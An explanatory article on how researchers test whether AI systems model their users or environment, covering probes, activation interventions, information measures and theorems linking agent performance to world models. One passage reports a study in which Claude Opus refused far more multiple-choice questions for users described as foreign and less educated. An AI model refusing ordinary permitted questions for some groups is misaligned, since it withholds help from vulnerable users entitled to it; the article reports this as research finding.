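# Testing Whether AI Systems Model Their Users or Environment

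## What it means to say that a system models something

Chatbots, game-playing programs and robot controllers all turn inputs into outputs. Most now use a neural network, which engineers train on examples instead of programming by hand. Training pushes the network toward correct outputs but doesn't specify how to produce them. The network may contain an *internal model*, a state inside it that represents something outside it and that its outputs depend on. Researchers call this a *world model* if it represents the environment or the process that generates the inputs, and a *user model* if it represents the person using the system, for example their age, expertise or intent. The network may instead rely on a *heuristic*, a shallow rule that gives correct outputs on familiar inputs without tracking the underlying *state*. This state consists of the facts about the world at a given moment that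 determine what can happen next, such as the position on a game board.

A system that models something and one that only predicts well near its training data can look alike from outside while the inputs stay familiar. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) notes that the difference matters in practice because the second system may fail badly on unfamiliar inputs.

### A chatbot that writes more simply for some people

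In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had two chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, play a physician breaking a diagnosis to a patient. Each of the 156 prompts gave the patient's age, gender, geographical group, education and illness. The researchers scored the resulting speeches with readability formulas, including the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which converts sentence length and syllables per word into a US school grade. Claude's speeches scored about grade 6.8 for patients with a high-school diploma or less and about 12.1 for patients with a medical degree. GPT-4o's scores rose less, from 8.3 to 11.2.

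The experiment cannot show that Claude has some idea of what its listener can follow, because every prompt stated the patient's education outright. Age is also a *confound*, another cause that would produce the same result. Children appeared only in the lowest education group, where they made up 12 of 60 prompts, and both systems wrote most simply for children, so some of the gap between education groups may be due to age.

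Two people might ask a chatbot the same medical question in ordinary conversation, without stating their schooling, and over many repetitions one of them might get shorter sentences and easier words. The repetitions are needed because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's systems, gives "use simpler language" as an example of a difference between groups of users that only emerges over several thousand chats.

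One explanation is that the network has formed a user model, an internal state that represents the person as having little medical knowledge. The network would have inferred this from the person's spelling, vocabulary and topic, and the state would then drive the style of the answer.

Another possibility is that the system reacts to certain words, so a plainly worded question draws a plainly worded answer and nothing inside the system stands for the person. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found something that looks like this, though with race rather than schooling. They gave three systems requests for medical, salary and legal advice, with various signals of who was asking. One system, OLMo-2, never guessed that a user was Black from prompts in African American Vernacular English, yet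 the dialect shifted its advice more than it shifted that of the other two. The ratios of its answers to dialect prompts over its answers to standard English prompts were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 across the three tasks, where 1 means no difference. Wording can therefore change answers without any guess about the person that the system will report. Tonneau and colleagues note that a reported guess is not direct evidence about internal states, which leaves open whether something inside OLMo-2 stood for race.

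The last explanation is that the product has supplied the network with a stored note, which has little to do with the network itself. Eloundou and colleagues describe how, by late 2024, ChatGPT could receive a user's name from its Memory feature or from a user-written profile, and it had access to a name in about 15% of users' chats. The notes have grown since. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes the change from saving notes during a conversation to having a background process write them from past chats. A user who once mentioned struggling with a leaflet might now get simple answers because a stored note includes a request for them or implies that they would help.

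A tester can check for the note fairly easily. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user can start a temporary chat as "Unpersonalized", which leaves out existing memories and custom instructions. If the simple style disappears there, the note caused it. Reading the list of sources under an answer is a weaker check, since OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response. If the style stays, the first two explanations remain possible. The tester can distinguish them by having the same person start a new conversation about another subject in different words. An inferred trait should carry over once the network has evidence for it, but a reaction to particular words should not.

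The explanations can also be true at the same time, because the network may build an internal state from the information in a note, just as it may from the user's own words.

It matters which one is right because a signal of low education can have worse effects than simpler wording. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. That year's Claude Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education and weak English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. Deleting a note would prevent these extra refusals only if a note caused them.

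### Networks, probes, interventions and bits

A *neural network* is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. Training sets its *weights*, the fixed numbers that govern those steps and hold what the network has learned in general. The temporary numbers it computes between an input and its output are its *activations*. In a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, each word or piece of a word becomes a long list of numbers. Each layer revises these lists using the earlier text, and the network uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next word. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for representations in the activations. The tests of internal models here do the same, because the activations hold what the network has computed about the particular input.

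In a toy example, a network takes a single number as input, 1 if the user has medical training and 0 if not. It copies this input to two activations, *a* and *b*. It writes long sentences if *b* is 1 and short ones if *b* is 0. It does not use *a*.

A *probe* is a small predictor that a researcher trains to read a chosen fact from the activations of a frozen network, one whose weights no longer change. A probe trained on either *a* or *b* would learn to report medical training without error.

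An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see whether the outputs change as predicted. A common kind, called *steering*, adds a chosen direction to the activations. When a trained user arrives, setting *b* to 0 makes the sentences short, but setting *a* to 0 instead has no effect. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the same operation for a board game. If one activation is 1 when a square holds a black piece, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it holds a white one, the researcher overwrites that number and checks whether the network's moves change to suit the altered board.

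*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a fact *X* whose possible values have probabilities *p*, it is

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p.

If half of all users have medical training, the uncertainty about the next one is exactly 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z),

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains once *Z* is known. In the toy network, *a* removes the whole bit. Had *a* matched the truth for only 90% of users in each group, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain and the mutual information would be 0.53 bits. An activation unrelated to the user's training would remove nothing.

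### The criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

Many disputes about whether neural networks "really" model the world arise because people mean different things by "model the world". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a four-part definition that an experimenter can check, using the example of a neural network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner.

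1. The *world*, W, is the real living room with the robot in it. Nobody needs a full mathematical description of it.
2. The *observation function*, α, turns the world into the network's input. For the robot this is the camera, which produces an image.
3. The network turns the image into commands for the motors. Cut it at a middle layer, so that a first half, f₁, goes from image to activations and a second half, f₂, goes from activations to commands.
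4. The *simplified world*, M, is the robot's state on a floor plan. Two maps lead to it. One, φ, starts from the real room, and the other, g, starts from the activations.

The activations contain a world model if both maps lead to the same place. For every state *w* of the world,

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Less formally, suppose one person looks at the room and marks the robot's position on the floor plan. Another person sees only the network's activations and applies g to them to mark the position. The condition holds if the two marks agree or nearly agree, since we can't expect exact equality from a real network.

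As it stands, the definition is far too broad. For any network and any function g, we can define φ as the result, which makes the equation true by construction. Li and colleagues therefore require both maps to come from classes of *simple* functions that the researcher fixes beforehand.

A simple g may be a linear function (a weighted sum of activations), a function that reads a single neuron, or a very small network. Without such a limit, g could perform the computation that the researcher wants to attribute to the network being tested. Suppose the robot's activations held only a copy of the camera image. A powerful enough g could itself compute the robot's position from the image, and its success would show only that the network had kept the image.

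Without restrictions on φ, M might be a quantity no one would recognise as a fact about the room. Where the world is itself mathematical, as when a network learns arithmetic, φ can be restricted using ordinary notions of a simple function. For living rooms and people, Li and colleagues use functions that a person can describe or a human labeller can compute, and they acknowledge that this class is vague. The vagueness is a problem for user models because, although "has a medical degree" is easy to label, the label for "would find this explanation too hard" depends on who does the labelling.

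A real example is the *sentiment neuron*, which Radford and colleagues reported in 2017. They trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose activation tracked whether a review was positive or negative. In the terms of the definition, the world includes the reviewers and their feelings, the observation function is the writing and collecting of reviews, and the simplified world is the reviewer's sentiment. A human labeller supplies φ. The map g is very simple, since it reads only that neuron.

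#### What "learned" adds

A simple map from activations to M shows little if an equally simple map exists from the raw input to M. Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if there is no such map from the input. This condition rules out cases more often than one might expect. Simple counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear picture of geography and of some social facts, so finding geography inside a language model with a linear probe does not by itself show that the network has a learned world model. The same problem arises with physical systems. For a system with *n* variables, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of one quantity are enough, under mild conditions, to reconstruct the dynamics of the whole system. A network that predicts the next reading may therefore represent the system faithfully because its input already did.

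The patients in the study by Yao and colleagues fail this condition because the prompt contained the words "medical degree", so a trivial function of the words can identify them. The result is less clear-cut in the ordinary conversation, where the probe has to outperform a linear predictor that sees only the user's words. This comparison is unfair when the input and activations differ greatly in size, and a network with random weights can then serve as a control. If a probe does as well on that network's activations, training does not explain the original probe's accuracy.

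A related condition is that a world model counts as *emergent* only if no simple function can compute it from the network's output. A network trained to name the sentiment of a review will naturally represent sentiment, so that representation is not emergent. The sentiment neuron meets this condition because its network was trained to predict characters.

#### What "causal" adds

Nothing so far connects M to what the network does. The activation *a* in the toy network satisfies the basic equation perfectly and is idle. Li and colleagues therefore ask whether changes in M lead to predictable changes in the output. In the strong version, M determines the output completely, which may be achievable for networks that do modular arithmetic and which they think unlikely ever to turn up inside ChatGPT. The weaker version needs only one aspect of the output, A, with a function h that extracts it and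 a function φ₂ that predicts it from M. For any activations *z*,

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)).

With the sentiment neuron, h is a human judgement of whether the generated text sounds positive. Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at 0 and the network produced negative text; they fixed it at 1 and the text turned positive. The neuron does not settle which character comes next, but it does steer the mood. (One later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction. Li and colleagues regard its results as unclear.)

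A mere correlation could satisfy this equation on ordinary inputs. For example, an activation that the system doesn't use would pass if it always rose and fell with one that the system does use. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing the equation on activations that no ordinary input produces, which have to be created by intervention.

#### What the criteria leave out

The robot may meet all these criteria and still be unable to predict where it would end up if it turned left. The criteria require the network to represent the present state, but not to simulate the effects of actions. Many people use "world model" to mean something that does simulate those effects, especially in reinforcement learning, where engineers often build a separate component to predict what each action will lead to. Li and colleagues offer their definition as a minimal one, to which others can add actions later,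 and meeting it is not evidence that a system plans.

The definition also allows for partial success. A world model may be *local*, working for some subjects and absent for others, and Li and colleagues suspect that no one will find more than this in a general-purpose system. It may also coexist with heuristics, as it seems to in Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A positive result therefore supports the claim that the world model explains part of the system's behaviour, but finding out how large a part requires a further measurement.

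### Present, used, accurate

People who say a chatbot "knows" its user's education level usually conflate three claims, each of which can be true while another is false.

The weakest claim is that the information is *present* in the activations, which a probe or an estimate of mutual information can establish. Many things carry information without modelling anything. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age and require no cognitive system. Likewise, a network can have high mutual information with some fact without having a state that functions as a representation of it.

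The next claim is that the system *uses* the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out Harding's (2023) criteria for representation, one of which is that the system must use the information in the activations to perform the task in question. This condition separates *b* from *a* in the toy network, and interventions are the direct way to test it.

The third is that the internal model is *accurate* enough to work on new inputs. Researchers check this on *test data*, examples that were not used in training, and careful testers include some that are unlike the training data. For Freeborn, a system understands a property of its target to the degree that its internal model captures real regularities compactly and predicts reliably over a wide range of conditions, so a system that has only memorised its training data ranks lowest.

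A system can use a representation that is inaccurate. Harding requires that a representation be capable of being wrong, while *Representation in large language models* drops this requirement from its own criteria. A tester can avoid taking a side by measuring accuracy separately, and an invented example shows why this is useful. Suppose half of a chatbot's users have medical training, and one activation switches on when a user writes "myocardial infarction" instead of "heart attack". The activation correctly indicates whether a user is trained for 95% of users in each group, so it carries about 0.71 bits of the 1 bit needed to tell the groups apart. An intervention confirms that it controls how technical the answers are, so the information is both present and used. Now the chatbot is moved to a hospital where half the patients have medical training but all of them copy "myocardial infarction"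 from a discharge letter. Because the activation responds to the phrase, it is on for everyone, carries 0 bits about training, and is right only for the trained half. It still controls the answers, so the other half get explanations they cannot follow.

Accurate outputs do not guarantee a model either. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses without error by using a stored list of all possible move sequences, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game.

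### What a tester needs access to

Which of these claims a tester can examine depends largely on what the owner of the system allows.

| Kind of test | Access needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the input and compare the answers | Outputs only | Whether behaviour is accurate on new inputs; anything about internal states only by inference |
| Train a probe | Activations, and labelled examples of the fact in question | Whether the information is present, and whether it stays accurate on new inputs |
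| Intervene | Activations, with the ability to change them while the network runs | Whether the system uses the information |
| Train the system further on a new task that depends on the same facts | Permission to retrain | Whether what it has learned carries over to the new task |

"Outputs only" can describe tests of the *deployed system*, which is the whole product with its instructions, stored memory, search and tools, or tests of the network through a developers' programming interface, which leaves out most of those additions. Testers sometimes confuse the two. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 through the interface, and they caution that users of the product may see different behaviour, because hidden instructions, moderation or later processing can change the answer. To find out why the chatbot writes simply for one person, a tester has to test the product that person uses, with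 the stored memory switched on and then off.

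## Work out what good performance already implies

A tester can sometimes infer from an agent's success that it has a model of its environment, without looking inside the network. The reasoning is that an agent that keeps reaching difficult goals must have learned something about how its environment works. Several theorems make this precise. The theorems' assumptions differ on which tasks the agent does well and how well it does them, and how much a tester can conclude depends on those assumptions.

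### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is whatever keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat in a room. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that the theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic *policy*, a rule that fixes one action for each situation. Conant and Ashby interpret that rule as a model. But the rule may pick the same action in every situation, so a heating switch stuck at "on" would count as a model of a room if constant heating happened to keep the room steadiest.

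The premises also fit few neural networks. Engineers train networks to predict text or earn rewards, which is rarely the same as keeping the entropy of the surroundings low, and a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random.

### Recovering the environment from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues start from an agent that succeeds at many different goals. Its environment has a finite set of states and at least two actions. For each state *s* and action *a*, a *transition probability* P gives the chance that the next state is *s′*. The agent sees the full state, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error. This definition is stricter in one respect than that of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which a robot can meet without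 being able to predict where a left turn would take it.

The simplest goal is to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. A tester can chain such goals into a sequence and join several sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair in a fixed order of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

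The theorem assumes a *regret bound*, a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds).

With δ = 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as any agent could. The agent's architecture and training don't matter.

Suppose a robot vacuum in the hall gets over the sill into the kitchen 70% of the time when it drives forward. The tester doesn't know this number and can only set goals for the vacuum and watch what it does. The procedure is as follows.

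1. Choose a number of attempts, say ten, and a threshold k.
2. Give the robot a goal with two ways to succeed. It can drive forward at once and then, in ten attempts at the sill, cross at most k times. Or it can turn at once and then, in ten attempts, cross more than k times.
3. Record the robot's first action, which reveals the option it has taken.
4. Repeat while raising k from 0 to 10. Find the smallest k at which the robot takes the "at most k" option, subtract one half and divide by ten.

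The robot has to make every attempt in the same way, so its only decision is which count is more likely. At k = 6, the "at most" option succeeds 35% of the time and the "more than" option 65%. At k = 7, the chances are 62% and 38%. A perfect agent therefore switches at 7, and the estimate is 0.65. With a hundred attempts, it would switch at 70, and the estimate would be 0.695. A less reliable agent with δ = 0.4 could still take the "more than" option at k = 7, because 38% is just over six-tenths of 62%. It would have to switch by k = 8, so the tester would get either 0.65 or 0.75.

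Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole environment. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Here n is the depth of the goal, and a goal of ten attempts has depth 21. For the sill, the error is at most 0.046 for a perfect agent at depth 201. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9), the bound is 0.145 at depth 201 and 0.046 at depth 2,001. Even a poor success rate on very long goals therefore implies an accurate model.

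The bound is much weaker for rare events. If driving forward sent the robot down the stairs once in a thousand times, the bound would allow a perfect agent at depth 201 an error of about 0.003, three times the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat the fall as impossible, which is a problem if the tester cares about the fall.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals all concern the very next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned any transition probability, because it only has to pick the best action. If all actions had the same effects, for example, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so the agent's choices wouldn't constrain them. A recommender that optimises only for the next click might contain a world model, but its success wouldn't show that it does.

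Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With agents trained on 500 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 at depth 50. With 10,000 steps, it fell to 0.034. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the regret bound. This is encouraging because real agents are likely to be uneven too. But the agents in this experiment had an explicit model of the transition probabilities and planned with it. Since the procedure used only their choices, the experiment is a fair test of whether it can extract an existing model, but not of whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

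Anyone who runs the procedure on a real agent should repeat it with the two first actions swapped. Otherwise an agent with a habit of driving forward would seem to favour the "at most" option. The agent should switch at about the same k both times. If it switches back and forth over a wide range of k, it isn't meeting a tight regret bound on these goals, so the estimate deserves little trust.

### Random policies and hidden states

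The proof by Richens and colleagues covers only deterministic agents that fully observe their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, with some tradeoffs.

An agent that can act at random could choose between the two options by flipping a coin. It would then succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent while revealing nothing, so Cifuentes requires δ < ½. Below that limit, the agent has to favour the likelier option when it is much likelier than the other, and the tester looks for the threshold at which the agent's more frequent first action changes. The error bound is looser than for a deterministic agent. For the sill, with a hundred attempts and δ = 0.2, it is 0.081 instead of 0.051. The theorem also assumes the agent's action probabilities are known, so in practice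 a tester has to repeat each query many times to estimate them.

The theorem still holds if the agent gets only partial observations, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to the true states. After the first action, the best policy can simply move at random until the required events have happened. The agent uses all its knowledge to choose that first action, and it may reach its goal without noticing. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For a chatbot, "the patient understands the diagnosis" is a goal about a true state, and "the patient says thank you" is a goal about an observation. Success at the second doesn't guarantee that the chatbot has modeled what the patient understood.

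Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original options include every order in which the successes and failures could occur, while he compares only two sequences, such as one success against several failures in a row. If a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row to a single success, but a single success to four failures, then P is at most (1 − P)³ and at least (1 − P)⁴, so P is between 0.276 and 0.318 after two questions.

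### How many bits an optimal policy carries

An agent that is good at only one thing should need to know less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much less. Their agent maximises a single reward that depends on the state, whether summed over a fixed time, discounted or averaged. Its policy is deterministic and has no memory, so it assigns one action to each state. With n states (n no longer means depth) and m actions there are mⁿ such policies. The observer starts out completely ignorant, with every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal then gives exactly

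I(environment; optimal policy) = n log₂ m bits.

The proof represents all possible environments as a region of volume V and divides it into one cell per policy, containing the environments where that policy is optimal. Environments where two policies tie for best take up no volume, so the cells cover essentially the whole region without overlapping.

The cells also have equal volume. With three states and two actions, left and right, there are 2³ = 8 policies. The policies "left, left, left" and "right, left, left" differ only in the first state. If we swap the effects of the two actions in that state, in any environment where the first policy is optimal, the second policy produces the same movements the first did before the swap, so it is optimal in the altered environment. The swap only exchanges coordinates, which leaves volumes unchanged, and repeating it restores the original environment,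 so the two cells have the same volume. The same argument works for any pair of policies.

So each of the 8 policies is optimal in one-eighth of the environments. Learning which policy is optimal shrinks the region from V to V/8, which provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, or one bit per state.

Three bits are too few to simulate this environment, which has 12 independent transition probabilities. They record which action is better in each state, but not how likely any outcome is. That is also why the three-bit result doesn't contradict the one about immediate goals. It applies even to an agent that maximises reward over a single step, provided the agent might start in any state. That agent's choices rule out seven-eighths of the environments, but each transition probability, taken on its own, could still be almost anything.

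The figure also depends on how much the observer already knows. Harwood and colleagues extend it to any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, but people usually know more than that, for example that a car's brake and accelerator aren't interchangeable. If the observer were already 90% sure which action was better in each of the three states, independently of the others, the optimal policy would supply only about 1.4 bits. For priors that change under relabelling, n log₂ m is the most the observer can gain on average.

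### From the theorems to real systems

To apply any of these results, a tester must know that the agent performs well, and nobody knows that for a real system. Harwood and colleagues assume exact optimality and leave near-optimal policies to future work. The regret bound allows for imperfect agents, but it compares the agent with the best possible one, whose success rate depends on the probabilities the tester wants to find. Richens and colleagues could calculate that success rate because they had generated the environment.

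The tester can partly get around this. No agent succeeds more than 100% of the time, so one that succeeds at a rate q must have δ ≤ 1 − q. On the either-or goals, though, even a perfect agent succeeds only about half the time near the switching point when there are many attempts. The tester can then show little more than δ ≤ ½, which is where Cifuentes's result for random policies stops holding.

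The environment may not fit the assumptions either. People change, so the transition probabilities change. A patient who has heard a diagnosis can't go back to not having heard it, which violates the assumption that every state is reachable from every other.

Even where the premises hold, the policy may contain the information without the information forming a distinct internal state. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model, for example to plan. To find the 70% in the robot vacuum, the tester has to combine its answers at many thresholds. During any one query, the activations need only determine which option it takes. A giant table listing the correct first action for every goal would also pass, like the stored list of moves for noughts and crosses. The theorems therefore can't replace measures of internal states, or establish that a system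 has an internal model in the sense used here.

Failure also doesn't show that a model is absent. An agent may know its environment well but plan badly, and a probe might then find a model that the procedure misses. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent has a model and acts nearly optimally according to it, the procedure recovers the probabilities the agent believes, whether or not they are correct.

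Good performance in one setting also leaves some uncertainty about how a system will behave in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent has a causal model, maximises its expected utility and correctly predicts the effect of every decision in its original environment. They then ask what an observer can predict about its behaviour in a new environment. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose blood pressure takes one of two values. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI then advises patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at the value that 40% of the original patients had.

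Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that the AI might have learned. Both match the original data exactly, including how often each treatment worked at each blood pressure.

| Causal model inside the AI | Treatment 0 works, with second drug | Treatment 1 works, with second drug | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

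An observer who has seen only the original behaviour can't tell which model the AI has, so they can't predict its choice. The models make different predictions for the 60% of patients whose blood pressure the drug would change, and nobody has seen those patients at the blood pressure the drug would produce.

This also shows when the observer can predict the AI's choice. To rule out treatment 0, the observer counts every unseen case as a failure for treatment 1 and a success for treatment 0, then checks whether treatment 1 still does better. In the original data, treatment 1 worked for everyone at the relevant blood pressure and treatment 0 worked for half of them. With 40% of patients at that value, this count gives treatment 1 a 40% success rate and treatment 0 an 80% one, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had been at that value and the treatments had worked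 equally well for them, the rates would have been 90% and 55%, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. In this example, the observer can rule it out when more than two-thirds of patients are at that value.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, cannot rule out any decision, however much earlier behaviour is on record. Data from the new setting can help but may not be enough. When they moved the medical AI to older patients, 90% of whom were known to have the relevant blood pressure, their bounds still could not rule out either treatment.

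The medical AI's two possible models differ in what causes what. An agent can succeed at new goals in an unchanged environment without learning this, but Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. A tester who wants to rely on a system in a new hospital should therefore change the conditions during testing, because success at more goals under the same conditions wouldn't show that the system has learned such a model.

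## Measure how much the system's internal state says about the world

Good performance can show that an agent's choices carry information about its environment, but not that any particular state inside the agent does. A tester who can read the activations can measure the information in them directly, in bits. The obvious measure, mutual information between the internal state and the world, can be high even when a system has no model of the world. A photograph shares many bits with the scene because light from the scene sets the value of each pixel, yet nobody would say the camera models the scene. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, argue that the camera only stores what its sensor received and learns nothing that will affect its future state.

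### Information beyond the sensors

Marstaller and colleagues count only the information that the internal state adds to the sensors. If E is the state of the environment, S the current sensor readings and M the internal state, their measure is

R = I(E; M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M).

H(E | S) is the uncertainty about the world given only the sensor readings, and H(E | S, M) is the uncertainty given both the sensor readings and the internal state.

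Suppose a robot vacuum passed a door a minute ago and now faces a wall. The door is open half the time, and the robot's sensor gives the same reading whether it is open or closed, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the door.

- If an activation records the door's position perfectly, no uncertainty remains, and R = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.
- If the record is right 90% of the time, whether the door is open or closed, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, so R = 0.531 bits.
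- If the robot is only a camera pointed at the door, its internal state copies the sensor reading. Anyone who has the reading can work out the state, so R = 0 at any resolution.

R therefore depends on the sensors as well as the memory. If the robot could see the door half the time, a perfect memory would score only 0.5 bits on average, because at those times it would add no information beyond what the sensors provide.

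R can also be high when the internal state alone contains no information about the environment. Suppose the sensor shows a fair coin flip unrelated to the door, and the memory records only whether the two match, counting heads as open and tails as closed. The memory by itself contains 0 bits of information about the door, but the memory and the coin together determine whether it is open, so R = 1. Reporting I(E; M) alongside R would catch such cases.

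A low R isn't always a fault, since some environments contain nothing worth remembering. In *Synchronizing to the Environment*, Crutchfield and Feldman (2001) measure how much there is to remember with the *excess entropy*, the mutual information between an environment's past and its future. A light that alternates between on and off has an excess entropy of 1 bit, and an agent that remembers whether the light was last on or off can predict every later state. A series of fair coin flips has an excess entropy of 0, because remembering past flips doesn't help predict future ones.

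### Agents that catch falling blocks

Marstaller and colleagues tested R on simulated agents. Each agent moves along the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid while a block two or four cells wide falls diagonally for 20 steps. The agent has to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. Its four upward-facing sensors have a two-cell gap in the middle, so most sensor patterns could come from either size of block. To succeed, the agent has to compare readings from different moments.

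The researchers evolved two kinds of controller, a neural network whose wiring could change and a *Markov network*, here a set of logic gates acting on binary nodes. Each had four sensor nodes, ten hidden nodes and two motor nodes. They ran evolution 200 times per architecture, for 10,000 generations each, and scored every controller on all 80 possible starts. As a baseline, they measured the fitness and R of 100,000 random controllers of each kind. The two architectures had similar baselines, and good random controllers were very rare.

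Average R rose with average fitness over the generations in both architectures. Among the 200 final Markov networks, the fitter ones tended to have higher R, with a Spearman correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). For the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, which is not significantly different from zero. Eighteen of the Markov runs produced a perfect controller, while the best neural networks handled 77 of the 80 starts.

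Marstaller and colleagues speculate that the neural networks struggled to form memories because their gates can only add up inputs and squash the total. But the networks may have formed memories that the measurement missed. Their hidden nodes take any value from −1 to 1, and the researchers reduced each value to its sign before calculating R. They argue that this introduces no bias, but their proof covers only very fine divisions, and they used two levels. If a network stored the block's size in the strength of an activation, the calculation would have missed it. The −0.10 is therefore poor evidence that the neural networks managed without internal models.

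A high R also doesn't show that the agent uses what it stores. Some indirect evidence suggests that the Markov networks did. As they evolved, the mutual information between their sensors and their next movement rose at first and then fell, while the variety of their movements stayed about the same. Their movements had come to depend less on the latest sensor reading and more on something else, though only an intervention could show which nodes were responsible.

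### Who chooses the facts

The block-catching world has 1,600 possible states. Marstaller and colleagues reduced these to four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the agent's left or right, whether it is small or large, and which way it is moving. They admit that this choice reflects their own bias about what matters and underestimates what an agent could discover. For example, tracking how soon the block will land would not raise an agent's score. The sensor readings also determine the first fact, so R for that fact at the current moment must be zero, and an agent can score at most 3 bits.

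Measuring each fact separately helps the tester see where it is stored. In a Markov network with a perfect score, some nodes mainly carried information about one fact, and others carried information about several. Marstaller and colleagues warn that a group of nodes can hold more information than its members do separately. For example, if two nodes match when the block is large and differ when it is small, each alone might carry 0 bits about size while the pair carries 1 bit, which a tester who checks nodes individually would miss.

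The tester can also measure information about the past by computing R with an earlier state of the world instead of the current one. In both architectures, R was higher for the world one step ago than for the present, rose again for two steps ago, and fell for three. The researchers suggest that this is because an agent needs at least two steps to work out which way a block is moving.

R does not depend on how the internal state encodes its information. The hidden and motor nodes together have 4,096 possible patterns, so a controller could in principle have a different pattern for each of the world's 1,600 states. R would then be as high as possible, even if the patterns were so scrambled that none of the controller's own gates could use them.

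### Why a language model scores zero

When measuring R, we can treat a language model with fixed weights like a camera. Its sensor reading S is the whole text of the conversation, and it computes its activations M from that text alone. Anyone with the text and the weights can reproduce the activations, so H(E | S, M) = H(E | S) and R = 0 for every fact about the world, however capable the model is.

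Going back to plain mutual information doesn't help, because of the *data-processing inequality*. No computation on a variable can increase its mutual information with something else:

I(E; f(S)) ≤ I(E; S).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this to BERT, an early language model. The paper assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations. In principle, an observer could then recover a sentence from its activations, so the activations carry exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does.

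In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved something close to that assumption for the standard kind of network behind chatbots. They showed that different prompts produce different activations at the last word with probability one, and they found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof doesn't cover some engineering choices, such as rounding numbers to save memory, but it does cover networks before training. The mutual information between a network's activations and the user is therefore the same whether the network has random weights or has been trained.

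Training gives a network knowledge that isn't in the conversation. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, proposes a measure like R that conditions on a system's whole history of inputs and actions, and expects it to be positive for systems that have learned from earlier experience. For a single network with fixed weights, the measure is still zero, because the weights stay the same whichever way the uncertain fact turns out. It can be positive if the tester compares networks trained in different worlds. Suppose half of a batch of vacuums trained in houses with the kitchen on the left and half in houses with it on the right. Given identical sensor histories, their activations could reveal up to 1 bit about which kind of house each one trained in.

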